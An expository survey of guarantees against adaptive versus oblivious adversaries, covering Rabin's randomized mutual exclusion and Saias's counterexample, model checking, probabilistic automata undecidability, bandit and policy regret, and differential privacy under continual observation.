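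A process needs only two steps to draw a number and, if that number equals the record, enter. The round therefore ends as soon as one process matches or beats everyone before it. If it ends with process 5, exactly five processes have competed and process 5 has won. The same holds for any m from 2 to n − 1, so given that m processes competed, process 1 wins with probability 0 instead of 2/(3m). The scheduler made the number of competitors depend on the lottery, though that number had seemed fixed for the round.

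Under this schedule, process 1 still has a reasonable chance of winning. With three processes that all draw new numbers, it wins whenever its number is strictly the highest, which has a probability of about 0.24, slightly more than 2/9. Only the conditional probability is zero. Saias therefore treats this as a fault in how Rabin stated the claim, and illustrates it with a simpler game. Someone tosses a coin up to 100 times, and an adversary may stop the game at any point. Suppose we claim that if the adversary allows all 100 tosses, at least 40 will be heads with probability at least 1/2. This claim is false, though it seems safe, because the adversary can stop the game at the first head. It then allows 100 tosses only if the first 99 are all tails, so there is at most one head.

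Two other readings of the sentence are true. The first covers only adversaries that are certain to allow 100 tosses. The second covers every adversary, and the claim is that, with probability at least 1/2, either the game stops early or 40 heads appear. Any guarantee that starts with "if" needs to be worded this precisely when the adversary can influence whether the condition holds.

### Stockpiling lottery numbers

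Rewording can't fix the algorithm, though, because the scheduler can also infer the hidden numbers. Suppose the critical section is free, and the scheduler gives one step to process j and then two steps to each of s other processes. If none of those s processes enters, none of them holds the highest number drawn so far, so j must have a higher number than all of them. The highest of s draws is usually close to log₂ s, so the scheduler can estimate j's number. It then gives j only the occasional step that fairness requires.

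Over many rounds, the scheduler sets aside half of all the processes in this way, with many at each level from five below log₂ n to four above. It then lets the other half, including the victim, draw their numbers while the critical section is occupied. Their highest number almost certainly falls within or above these levels. When the section becomes free, the scheduler gives steps to the processes it set aside. The random round number should make them discard their old lottery numbers, but it has only 100 possible values, so about one in a hundred old round numbers matches by chance. A process enters immediately if its round number matches and its old lottery number equals the record.

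Saias proves that the victim's chance of winning is at most e^−32 + cⁿ for some constant c below 1. The constants in the proof are poor, so the bound falls below 2/(3n) only with roughly three million processes or more. Saias also describes a failure with just six processes, in a variant by Ben-Or that keeps only one-bit numbers. In that run, the order of entries reveals the relevant bits, and process 2 then has no chance of winning the round.

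The lottery numbers are persistent randomness, like the vault's code, and the scheduler learns a little more about the remaining numbers from each entry.

Kushilevitz and Rabin (1992), in *Randomized mutual exclusion algorithms revisited*, accept this diagnosis and modify the algorithm. According to Saias, the new version holds each competition a round ahead and resets the processes' variables in the code. McIver, Cohen and Morgan, in *Using Probabilistic Kleene Algebra for Protocol Verification*, describe a protocol based on Rabin's. Each round has a voting phase, when processes draw numbers, and a notification phase, when they find out who won. Notification can't start until the critical section is free. If voting has ended by then, the scheduler learns about the draws too late to change who takes part.

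Saias also proves that Rabin's bound of 2/(3m) does hold if the scheduler settles the set of competitors before it can learn anything from the current lottery and every competitor draws a new number. Given any history, the set of competitors is then fixed and the draws are independent of it, so Rabin's symmetry argument works. Replacing persistent randomness with fresh randomness thus gives a bound that holds given every history.

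*Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* goes further than Rabin by including algorithms that work even if the scheduler knows the results of future draws.

### Guarantees for a class of schedulers

A precise claim should say which schedulers it covers. In a chapter written partly with Roberto Segala, Saias uses statements of the form

U —(t, p)→ U′ for all schedulers in a class C.

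This means that from any state in the set U, under any scheduler in C, the system reaches a state in U′ within time t with probability at least p. Two such statements can form a chain. If the system gets from U to U′ within time t₁ with probability at least p₁, and from U′ to U″ within t₂ with probability at least p₂, then it gets from U to U″ within t₁ + t₂ with probability at least p₁p₂.

The chain requires C to be *execution closed*. Once the system reaches U′, the scheduler's choices may depend on what happened earlier, so C must also contain a scheduler that behaves from the start as this one does after that history. The class of all schedulers that can use the full history meets this condition. The class of schedulers that give process 1 the first turn doesn't, because such a scheduler may give process 2 the second turn.

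Saias and Segala's statements apply to the Lehmann–Rabin algorithm for the dining philosophers problem, in which n processes sit in a ring and each needs the resources on both sides of it. The statements hold for every scheduler that knows the whole past, including every coin toss, but must let each active process move within one unit of time. If some process is trying to get its resources, then with probability at least 1/8 some process gets both within 13 units of time. The expected time until some process gets both is at most 63 units.

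Even simple claims about independent coins need rewording in such proofs. Suppose processes P and Q each have a fair coin, and the scheduler lets Q toss only if P gets heads. When both toss, P gets heads and Q gets tails half the time, not a quarter. Saias and Segala instead count a run as good if each coin either shows the desired side or is never tossed. With two fair coins, the probability of a good run is at least 1/4 under every scheduler.

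### Policies and fixed words in a model checker

A *model checker* is a program that computes whether a model of a system has a given property. For random systems under outside control, the usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), another name for the controlled Markov chains mentioned earlier. The checker finds the highest probability of harm over all policies that choose actions based on the current state. A *probabilistic automaton* can have the same states and transitions, but it reads a sequence of input symbols fixed in advance, so its highest probability of harm is a maximum over fixed action sequences.

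A two-step example separates them. The first action leads to state L or state R with probability 1/2 each. The second action names one of the two states, and harm occurs if it names the actual state. The calculations are:

- Best policy: ½ · max(1, 0) + ½ · max(0, 1) = 1.
- Best fixed word: max(½ · 1 + ½ · 0, ½ · 0 + ½ · 1) = ½.

The policy takes a maximum in each state and then averages over the states, while whoever writes the word must average first and then choose one letter for both states. McIver and colleagues build this difference into an algebra of programs. In ordinary algebra, a(b + c) equals ab + ac. If a is a coin toss and "+" is a scheduler's choice, the scheduler chooses after the toss on the left side and before it on the right, so the two sides are no longer equal.

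The order of maximum and average also explains why policies are easier to check. In an MDP with T rounds, let V_t(s) be the highest probability of harm from state s at round t. Then

V_t(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The checker starts with the last round, where V is 1 for harmful states and 0 for the others, and works backwards. This *backward induction*, which some shields for AI agents also use to decide what to block, needs only one number per state and round. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 rounds, it takes about a billion multiplications.

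No such table exists for fixed words, because the best next letter depends on the probabilities of all the states the system might be in. A simple search would have to try 10¹⁰⁰ words. The policy maximum is still an upper bound for fixed words, since every fixed word is also a policy. But if this bound exceeds δ, the fixed words may or may not be safe, as the two-step example shows.

*Randomised Mutual Exclusion (Rabin)*, a case study for the model checker PRISM, applies this method to Rabin's algorithm. PRISM's logic can't express Rabin's conditional claim, so the study computes a simpler quantity, the lowest probability, over all schedulers, that a process about to draw will be the next to enter. Harm here means losing the round. In the model, the round number takes two values instead of 100. The model also splits each draw into two steps and forbids the scheduler from interrupting between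 them, since otherwise the scheduler could stop the process from drawing at all. With ten processes, the model has 3.5 · 10¹⁵ states, and each check takes about 200 seconds.

| Highest lottery number already held | 3 processes | 10 processes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no numbers yet) | 0.237 | 0.072 |
| At most 3 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| At most 5 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Any | 0 | 0 |
| For comparison: 2/(3n) | 0.222 | 0.067 |

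When no process holds a number, even a scheduler that sees everything can't push the probability below 2/(3n). The probability falls to 0 only because the scheduler can use numbers that other processes have already drawn. Saias's schedules refute Rabin's claim because they rely only on what Rabin's scheduler can observe. The zero probabilities in this model wouldn't refute it on their own, since the schedulers here see more than Rabin allowed.

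### Why no program can check every fixed word

*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* describes how the difficulty of planning depends on what the agent sees when the length of the run is unlimited. If the agent sees the full state and the model lists all its states, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time for many kinds of MDP. If the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether some policy exceeds a given threshold. An agent that sees nothing has to follow a fixed sequence of actions. Rabin's scheduler sees part of the state, so claims about schedulers of that kind are also undecidable in general.

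Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces the result for fixed words to Nasu and Honda in 1969. Most papers credit Paz, whose 1971 book reproduces Nasu and Honda's proof and acknowledges them in its notes. Condon and Lipton sketched a different proof in 1989, which Madani, Hanks and Condon later published in detail. This proof uses *two-counter machines*, simple computers whose finite program can only raise, lower and test two counters. These machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so it is undecidable whether a given one ever halts. For each machine, Condon and Lipton construct a probabilistic automaton that accepts some word with probability above 0.99 if the machine halts, and accepts every word with probability at most 0.01 if it doesn't.

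The word should be a record of the machine's computation, with each counter value written as a block of that many identical symbols. The automaton has a finite memory. It can check the format and the program steps, but it can't count long blocks to see whether a counter has changed correctly. Instead, it compares two blocks by a contest between two players, "Different" and "Same", who each have two coins:

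- Different tosses one coin twice for every symbol in the first block, and the other twice for every symbol in the second.
- Same tosses both coins once for every symbol in either block.
- A player scores if at least one of its coins always lands heads and neither of the opponent's does.

If the blocks are equally long, every coin gets the same number of tosses and the players have equal chances. If the blocks have 10 and 22 symbols, one of Different's coins gets only 20 tosses, while both of Same's coins get 32. Different is then at least 2¹¹ = 2048 times as likely to score as Same. The automaton detects smaller differences by comparing the remainders of the two lengths after division by 12.

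The automaton counts a vote for the record if Same scores in every comparison, and a vote against if Different does. Usually neither happens, so the word has to repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts at the first vote for the record and rejects after ten votes against. With a true record of a halting computation, both kinds of vote are equally likely, so ten votes against come first with probability 1/1024. With a false record, votes against are at least 2048 times as likely as votes for, and the automaton almost always rejects. A program that could tell whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2 could therefore tell whether the machine halts, which no program can do for every machine. Even a rough estimate of the highest acceptance probability is impossible to compute in general, because it would distinguish the machines that halt (above 0.99) from those that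 don't (below 0.01).

The proof requires that the writer can't see the coins. An agent that could see them might extend a block until both of Different's coins had shown tails and the remainders agreed, after which the contest could no longer reveal a wrong length. The proof also needs words of unlimited length. By Rote's estimate, a computation of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, or more than 5 · 10¹⁵ for five steps. If the length were limited, a program could in principle try every word. But Rote shows that the problem remains undecidable even for a small automaton, with 11 states and one fixed set of transitions, where only the starting probabilities vary.

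### The adaptivity gap

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák introduced the *adaptivity gap* to measure how much an agent can gain by reacting in the *stochastic knapsack* problem. The knapsack has a fixed capacity, and each item has a known value and an independent random size that the packer learns only when putting the item in. Packing stops at the first item that doesn't fit, and that item earns nothing. The adaptivity gap is the expected value under the best policy divided by the expected value under the best fixed order.

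Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kg. Item A is worth 2 and weighs 1 kg or 6 kg with equal probability. Item B is worth 1 and weighs 4 kg, and item C is worth 2 and weighs 9 kg. The best policy packs A first, then adds C if A weighs 1 kg and B if A weighs 6 kg. Its expected value is 2 + ½ · 2 + ½ · 1 = 3.5. The best fixed order has an expected value of 3, so the gap, the ratio of the two values, is 7/6.

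Dean, Goemans and Vondrák proved that this gap is at most 4 for any set of items. If we count any item larger than the knapsack as exactly filling it, the items a policy tries have a total size of at most twice the capacity, since everything before the last item fits. Because even an adaptive policy must choose each item before learning its size, the average sizes of the items it tries also add up to at most twice the capacity in expectation. This limit applies to every policy, and a fixed order chosen using it achieves a constant fraction of the best policy's value.

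For harm, the corresponding gap is the highest failure probability of any policy divided by the highest of any fixed sequence. No constant bounds this gap in all cases. If it were always at most 4, for example, a fixed-sequence guarantee of one in a million would give a policy guarantee of four in a million, a difference few people would worry about. The gap is 2 in the two-step example, and k if there are k equally likely states instead of two. If an agent sees each coin before naming it, as in one version of the ten-coin game, the gap over T rounds is 2^T, the largest the union bound allows with two actions.

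The gap in the knapsack problem stays small because the packer learns from a packed item's size how much room is left, but nothing about the items still outside. Knowing the remaining room affects the value of later choices only through the budget. In the coin game, each action has to match the observation before it, so a fixed sequence loses a factor of 2 in every round.

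## Bandits and repeated prediction

In repeated prediction, as in caching, a learner chooses at random and its environment reacts. The learner competes with a weaker benchmark than the best offline algorithm, which allows some guarantees for fixed sequences to extend almost unchanged to adaptive opponents. However, the benchmark can lose its meaning once the opponent reacts.

### The game and its regret

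In each of n rounds, a learner picks one of N actions while an opponent assigns every action a loss between 0 and 1. Neither sees the other's current choice before choosing. The learner then sees every action's loss under *full information*, or only the loss of the action it picked under *bandit feedback*. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. The learner aims for regret that grows more slowly than n, so that the average regret per round tends to zero.

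A deterministic learner can't achieve this. The opponent predicts each action and gives that action a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses 10,000, while the best fixed action loses at most 1,000. The learner therefore draws its action I_t from a probability distribution p_t.

Here, the action sequence is the sequence of outcomes y₁, …, y_n that the opponent chooses, which set the losses. All the randomness comes from the learner. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) consider an oblivious opponent realistic for weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but not for the stock market.

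### From fixed outcomes to an adaptive opponent

Let ℓ(i, y) be the loss of action i under outcome y, and let ℓ(p, y) be the average loss when the learner draws its action from p. Lemma 4.1 in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book has one condition: p_t must depend only on the past outcomes, and not on the learner's own past draws. Suppose that for constants B and C, every fixed sequence of outcomes and every action i,

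E[Σ_t ℓ(I_t, y_t)] − C · Σ_t ℓ(i, y_t) ≤ B.

With C = 1, this is a bound on expected regret. Then against any adaptive opponent, whose outcomes Y_t are now random:

- For every action i, Σ_t ℓ(p_t, Y_t) − C · Σ_t ℓ(i, Y_t) ≤ B, with certainty.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the realized loss satisfies Σ_t ℓ(I_t, Y_t) − C · min_i Σ_t ℓ(i, Y_t) ≤ B + √((n/2) ln(1/δ)).

The first part holds because fixing the outcomes also fixes every distribution p_t, which makes the learner's expected loss the number Σ_t ℓ(p_t, y_t). The assumption is therefore a list of deterministic inequalities, one for each sequence of outcomes and each action. This is the deterministic case from the first section, so the guarantee covers whatever sequence the adaptive opponent produces.

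The second part comes from the randomness in the learner's draws. Given any history, Y_t is fixed and the learner draws I_t independently from p_t, so ℓ(I_t, Y_t) − ℓ(p_t, Y_t) has mean zero. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, the sum of these differences exceeds √((n/2) ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ.

The exponentially weighted forecaster meets the lemma's condition. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−η · past loss), with η = √(8 ln N / n), and its expected regret is at most √((n/2) ln N). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107. With δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 152, so the realized regret against an adaptive opponent exceeds 259 with probability at most 1%.

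Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, prove a version for expected losses in which the benchmark can be any function of the outcomes. An oblivious opponent maximizes once, before all the draws, while an adaptive one maximizes again after each draw. Maximizing after the draw doubled the probability of harm in the two-step model-checking example, but it makes no difference in Hutter and Poland's setting, because the learner's future losses depend on the outcomes and on new draws but not on old ones. The opponent's best continuation is therefore the same whatever the learner has drawn.

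### Fresh and reused noise

Another way to randomize is to add noise to each action's total loss so far. Without noise, a learner that always picks the action with the lowest total can do badly. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, give an example with two actions. The first round's losses are 0 and 1/2, and after that the losses alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while sticking to either action would lose 1 in only about half of them.

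*Follow-the-perturbed-leader*, which dates to work by James Hannan in the 1950s, adds a random number to each action's total and picks the action with the lowest sum. If the learner draws new numbers in every round, p_t depends only on the totals, and Lemma 4.1 applies. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the expected regret is at most 2√(nN) when the noise is uniform between 0 and √(nN). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 283, or 435 with the extra term for δ = 0.01.

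The learner could also draw the noise once and reuse it. For any fixed sequence of outcomes, this doesn't change the expected total, which is the sum of the rounds' expectations, because the noise has the same distribution in each round. But Kalai and Vempala warn that an adaptive adversary could work out the noise from the learner's decisions and cause large regret.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The opponent assigns no losses in the first round and sees which action the learner picks, say A. It then gives A a loss of 1 in every round until A's total is too high for the noise to offset and the learner switches to B. The opponent's prediction is wrong in that one round. From then on, it knows the difference between the two totals at which the learner switches, so it can predict every choice and give the chosen action a loss of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at least 9,998.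 The opponent has assigned a total loss of 9,999 across the two actions, so one of them has lost at most 4,999, and the regret is at least 4,999.

The lemma's proof fails at its second step. The first inequality still holds, and the learner's loss on these outcomes, averaged over all possible noise, is only about 5,000. But the reused noise is persistent randomness, and the learner's earlier choices reveal which noise it drew. Given the history, the next action therefore no longer has the distribution p_t, and the realized loss drifts further from the average each round. Data summaries that answer many queries from one random sample have the same weakness.

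Reused noise is still useful in proofs. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) first bounds the expected regret for a single noise vector and an oblivious adversary, because this case is the simplest to analyze. The bound also holds for independent noise vectors, since the expected regret is the same, and it then extends to a high-probability bound against an adaptive adversary.

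Correlating the noise across rounds also has a practical advantage, since a learner that draws fresh noise may switch actions often. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) notes that follow-the-perturbed-leader can switch actions with probability 1/2 in each round, and instead builds up the noise from one small coin flip per action in each round. Kalai and Vempala propose a "lazy" variant that correlates the noise so that its decision rarely changes. They apply it to a search tree, which can be rearranged so that popular items are quick to find. With 100 items and a million look-ups, the lazy variant rebuilds the tree about 10,000 times in expectation instead of considering a new tree at every look-up. On any fixed sequence, its expected loss in each round equals that of the version with fresh noise, but the guarantee covers only oblivious adversaries.

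### When the learner sees only its own losses

Lemma 4.1 doesn't cover bandit feedback. A bandit learner sees only the losses of the actions it drew, so its next distribution depends on its past draws even if it uses fresh randomness throughout. Hutter and Poland point out that their result fails for the same reason. Some bandit algorithms do have regret bounds against adaptive opponents, but these need their own proofs. One is Exp3, a bandit version of exponential weighting, whose regret is at most √(7nN ln N), or about 1,270 for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. (Actions are called arms in this setting.)

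But no proof can close the gap in every case. *Static regret* is the regret defined above, and *dynamic regret* compares the learner with the best arm in each separate round. Suppose there are N arms and T rounds, and the losses stay constant within each of S stretches. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible static regret is √(NT) and the best possible dynamic regret is √(SNT). The same algorithm can achieve either one, depending on its settings. Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 that no algorithm can achieve both at once against an adaptive adversary. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) shows that this remains true even if the learner observes losses without noise and knows S. It also shows that, under the same conditions, one algorithm can achieve both against an oblivious adversary.

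Their warm-up example shows the reason. Suppose 10,000 rounds form 100 epochs of 100 rounds each. Arm 1 always has a loss of 1/2. Arm 2 has a loss of 1, except that once in each epoch it drops to 0 for L rounds, where L is at most 50. The learner can treat an epoch in two ways:

- If it stays with arm 1, its static regret against arm 1 is 0 and its dynamic regret is L/2.
- If it tries arm 2 with probability 1/10 in each round, and stays there once it finds the dip, trying costs up to 5 in expectation. It finds the dip after about ten rounds and then gains 1/2 per round. Its expected static regret is at most 10 − L/2, and its dynamic regret is at most 10.

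The first way is better for short dips and the second for long ones. With a cutoff at L = 20, static regret is never positive and dynamic regret is at most 10 per epoch. The learner doesn't know L in advance, but Qian and Wei show how it can learn to mix the two ways well enough using Blackwell approachability, a method for controlling several objectives at once.

An adaptive adversary ends the dip as soon as the learner finds it. The learner can still lose 5 per epoch by exploring, but now gains at most 1/2 each time it finds a dip. Qian and Wei prove that in this type of game, every learner has static regret of order T^(5/8) or dynamic regret of order T^(7/8), whereas T^(1/2) and T^(3/4) are possible against an oblivious adversary.

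Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, removes the special conditions. Zhang measures regret against the best sequence of arms that changes at most S times. A single algorithm that isn't given S achieves regret of √((S+1)NT), up to logarithmic factors, for every S at once and for any losses fixed in advance. Its main learner starts with a low learning rate. Subroutines run on time intervals of many different lengths and test whether some arm would have done better on that interval. When the improvement they find passes a threshold, the main learner doubles its learning rate. Marinov and Zimmert's result shows that no such algorithm exists for adaptive adversaries.

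### Regret against an opponent that would have acted differently

All these bounds compare the learner's loss with the loss of the best arm on the losses that actually occurred. If the opponent is oblivious, the best arm's loss is also what the learner would have lost by always playing that arm. An adaptive opponent might have chosen quite different losses if the learner had done so.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make the difference visible by writing the loss in round t as a function f_t of all the learner's actions so far, X₁, …, X_t. The opponent can choose these functions in advance without losing any power, since they already contain its reactions. The two kinds of regret are then:

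- Ordinary regret: E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)].
- *Policy regret*: E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret replaces the learner's action with the comparison arm y in each round but keeps the opponent's reactions to the learner's real actions. No player could ever face this situation. Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can reduce its ordinary regret by raising the losses of the arms it is compared with. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain arm, the opponent gives every arm a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always plays this arm has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, but its regret stays near zero because the other arms have the same loss in those rounds.

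Their Theorem 1 shows that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive opponent. Suppose there are ten arms and 10,000 rounds, and the learner draws its first arm uniformly. The opponent assigns no losses in the first round. If the learner's first draw was arm 1, the opponent assigns every arm a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, it assigns every arm a loss of 0 in those rounds.

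The learner has a 1/10 chance of drawing arm 1 first, in which case it loses 9,999, so its expected loss is 999.9. Its ordinary regret is 0, since all arms have the same loss in each round. But a player who always chose arm 2 would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is 999.9. Changing the probabilities of the first draw doesn't help the learner, because the opponent can penalize whichever arm is most likely. With N arms, that arm has a probability of at least 1/N, so the policy regret is at least (T − 1)/N.

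This opponent punishes an irreversible mistake that the learner could not have foreseen. Arora and colleagues also describe an opponent that works against Exp3 without permanently punishing its first choice. It copies Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will play that arm next. This drives Exp3 towards equal probabilities, and with ten arms it then loses about 0.1 per round. A player who stuck to one arm would see that arm's loss fall towards zero, because the copied calculations would assign a lower and lower probability to an arm that keeps incurring losses.

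Some papers still use ordinary regret for adaptive opponents. For example, *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows an adaptive adversary and compares the learner with the best arm in hindsight. Such a bound is correct, but it limits only how much the learner could have gained by replacing its actions while the losses stayed the same, not how much it could have gained by behaving differently from the start.

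### Opponents that forget

An algorithm can keep policy regret low if the adversary has limited memory. An adversary is *m-memory-bounded* if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has m = 0. Arora and colleagues use *batching* to convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret against memory-bounded adversaries. The new algorithm plays each arm the original algorithm chooses for τ rounds in a row, then gives the original algorithm the average loss as the feedback for a single round.

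After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers nothing except the current arm. The losses are then the same as if the learner had played this arm from the beginning, so ordinary and policy regret can differ only in the first m rounds of each batch. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For an algorithm with R(J) proportional to √J, the first term grows like √(τT), since longer batches leave fewer chances to learn. The second term shrinks like T/τ. The two terms balance when τ is about T^(1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). The learner can choose τ without knowing m.

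With Exp3, ten arms and m = 1, Arora and colleagues' formula for τ gives batches of about four rounds when the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The bound is then roughly 5,000, or 0.5 per round. For a million rounds, the batches are about 18 rounds long and the bound is roughly 109,000, or 0.11 per round. The guarantee is therefore useful only in long games, and the bound grows in proportion to m + 1.

### Switching costs and the matching lower bound

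The simplest opponent with a memory of one is an oblivious opponent that adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever the learner changes arms. An investor who pays a commission on every trade faces this kind of loss. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that such an opponent can force a bandit learner's policy regret to at least T^(2/3)/40.

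The losses of arm 1 follow a random walk that takes a step of typical size 1 each round. Arm 2 follows the same walk, shifted up or down by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays on one arm sees only a random walk, so it has to switch arms to learn which is better. When T is a million rounds, the gap between the arms is 0.01. The random step between two rounds is about 100 times larger, so the learner needs on the order of 100² = 10,000 switches to detect the gap, and these add 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it has to guess, and a wrong guess adds 0.01 per round, which also totals 10,000.

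The losses in this construction can drift outside any fixed range. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres later proved the lower bound for losses between 0 and 1, up to a logarithmic factor. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settles the remaining question. For K arms and unit switching costs, the smallest possible regret is, up to a constant factor,

K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3),

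or T if that is smaller. Simple batching is therefore not quite optimal. Gan's algorithm still works in blocks, but it switches arms up to four times at random moments within each block. It gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch, where a random walk has had the least time to move. For two arms and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, although the constants in the proof could outweigh it.

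Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also compare the two kinds of feedback. Ignoring logarithmic factors, policy regret grows as follows:

| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of one action | Between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of two or more actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

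For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. With full information, the lazy variant of follow-the-perturbed-leader achieves √T despite switching costs, because it can compare all arms without trying them. The T^(2/3) in the fourth row surprised Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, since earlier work had suggested that switching rarely is enough to handle an opponent with a short memory. The two rates differ even though the learner can switch rarely in both cases.

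The bandit lower bound depends on losses that are linked from round to round. If each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can estimate an arm's average loss by playing it for many rounds in a row. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) cites a result that about K log log T switches are then enough to achieve the usual regret rate of √(KT). In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the switching cost disappears from the formula for the best long-run regret when rewards are independent and equal to 0 or 1. An argument that switching adds little regret in a random environment therefore doesn't carry over to arbitrary losses, even if they are all fixed in advance.

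### Policy regret in Markov games

In a *Markov game*, both players' actions also change the state of their surroundings, so each player follows a policy instead of repeating one action. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend policy regret to this setting. They show that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or if the way it reacts changes over time. Even a stationary opponent with a short memory is too hard if the learner has exponentially many strategies, because the learner may be unable to infer the opponent's reaction to one strategy from its reaction to another. They therefore assume that the opponent is also *consistent*, meaning that it responds similarly to similar strategies, and give algorithms with policy regret of order √T. This doesn't conflict with the T^(2/3) lower bound for bandits, because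 that bound relies on a random walk that a stationary opponent can't produce.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) treats games in which the players don't see the full state. The opponent chooses its policy by applying a fixed function to the learner's last m policies, so its response stops changing once the learner has used the same policy for m episodes, much as it does inside a batch. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, evaluated against the opponent's settled response to that policy. The learner can observe the settled response to any policy by repeating that policy for m episodes, whereas in the game with ten arms a single wrong first action permanently hid the better outcome.

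## Differential privacy when inputs depend on earlier outputs

Statistical agencies and technology companies use *differential privacy* to publish figures about many people while revealing little about any one of them. The algorithm adds random noise, and the guarantee limits how much one person's record can change the odds of any output. When data arrive over time and people react to the published figures, the guarantee has two versions. The fixed-sequence version covers every sequence of inputs chosen in advance, and the policy version also covers inputs that depend on earlier outputs. The fixed-sequence version implies the policy version when the parameter δ in the definition is zero, but it may not when δ is positive.

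### One output, many outputs and the privacy game

Two datasets are *neighbors* if they differ in one person's record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors x and x′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. A positive δ allows the probability to rise by a further δ. An algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ and otherwise outputs nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0. So δ works much like a failure probability and has to be tiny. The guarantee is *pure* if δ = 0 and *approximate* if δ is positive.

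Some figures need regular updates, such as the number of COVID-19 cases, an example from *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2021). Under *continual observation*, an algorithm receives a stream of T records, one at a time, and publishes an output after each. One record can affect every later output, so the inequality has to hold for the whole list of T outputs. The original definition applies to each pair of neighboring streams fixed in advance, so it is a fixed-sequence guarantee in which the input stream is the action sequence.

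Published outputs can also influence later records. Li, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error*, give the example of a platform that reports a city's traffic, since drivers choose their routes by the reports and so change the traffic. Jain and colleagues define privacy for such streams through a game:

1. The game has a hidden side, left or right, which stays the same throughout.
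2. In each round, the adversary looks at all earlier outputs and chooses the next record.
3. In one round of its choice, the adversary names two records instead. The algorithm receives the first if the side is left and the second if it is right.
4. After each record, the algorithm publishes an output, which the adversary sees.

Privacy for adaptive inputs is a policy guarantee. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-private in this sense if, for every adversary, the probabilities of what the adversary sees under the two sides satisfy the inequality above.

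### The random string

*Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman, 2026) describes an algorithm that satisfies oblivious differential privacy but not adaptive differential privacy. The algorithm holds a sensitive dataset and publishes a random string r of λ bits at step one. At each later step, it publishes the dataset if the incoming record equals r, and 0 otherwise.

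A record fixed in advance equals r with probability 2^−λ. By the union bound, a fixed stream of T records triggers the leak with probability at most T/2^λ, so the algorithm is (0, T/2^λ)-private for fixed streams. For a 40-bit string and 1,000 steps, δ is about 10⁻⁹. An adaptive adversary reads r at step one, submits it as the second record and receives the dataset with certainty. A longer string would reduce δ for fixed streams but would not prevent this attack, because the adversary could still copy the string.

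This algorithm is contrived, but it is a simplified version of a less artificial one from *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators on Adaptive Streams* (Denisov, McMahan and colleagues, 2022). That algorithm has no hidden trigger and only adds noise to two vectors. The first vector is always zero, so the first output reveals the first noise vector. The second noise vector is full-sized in every direction except the direction of the first noise vector, where it is much smaller.

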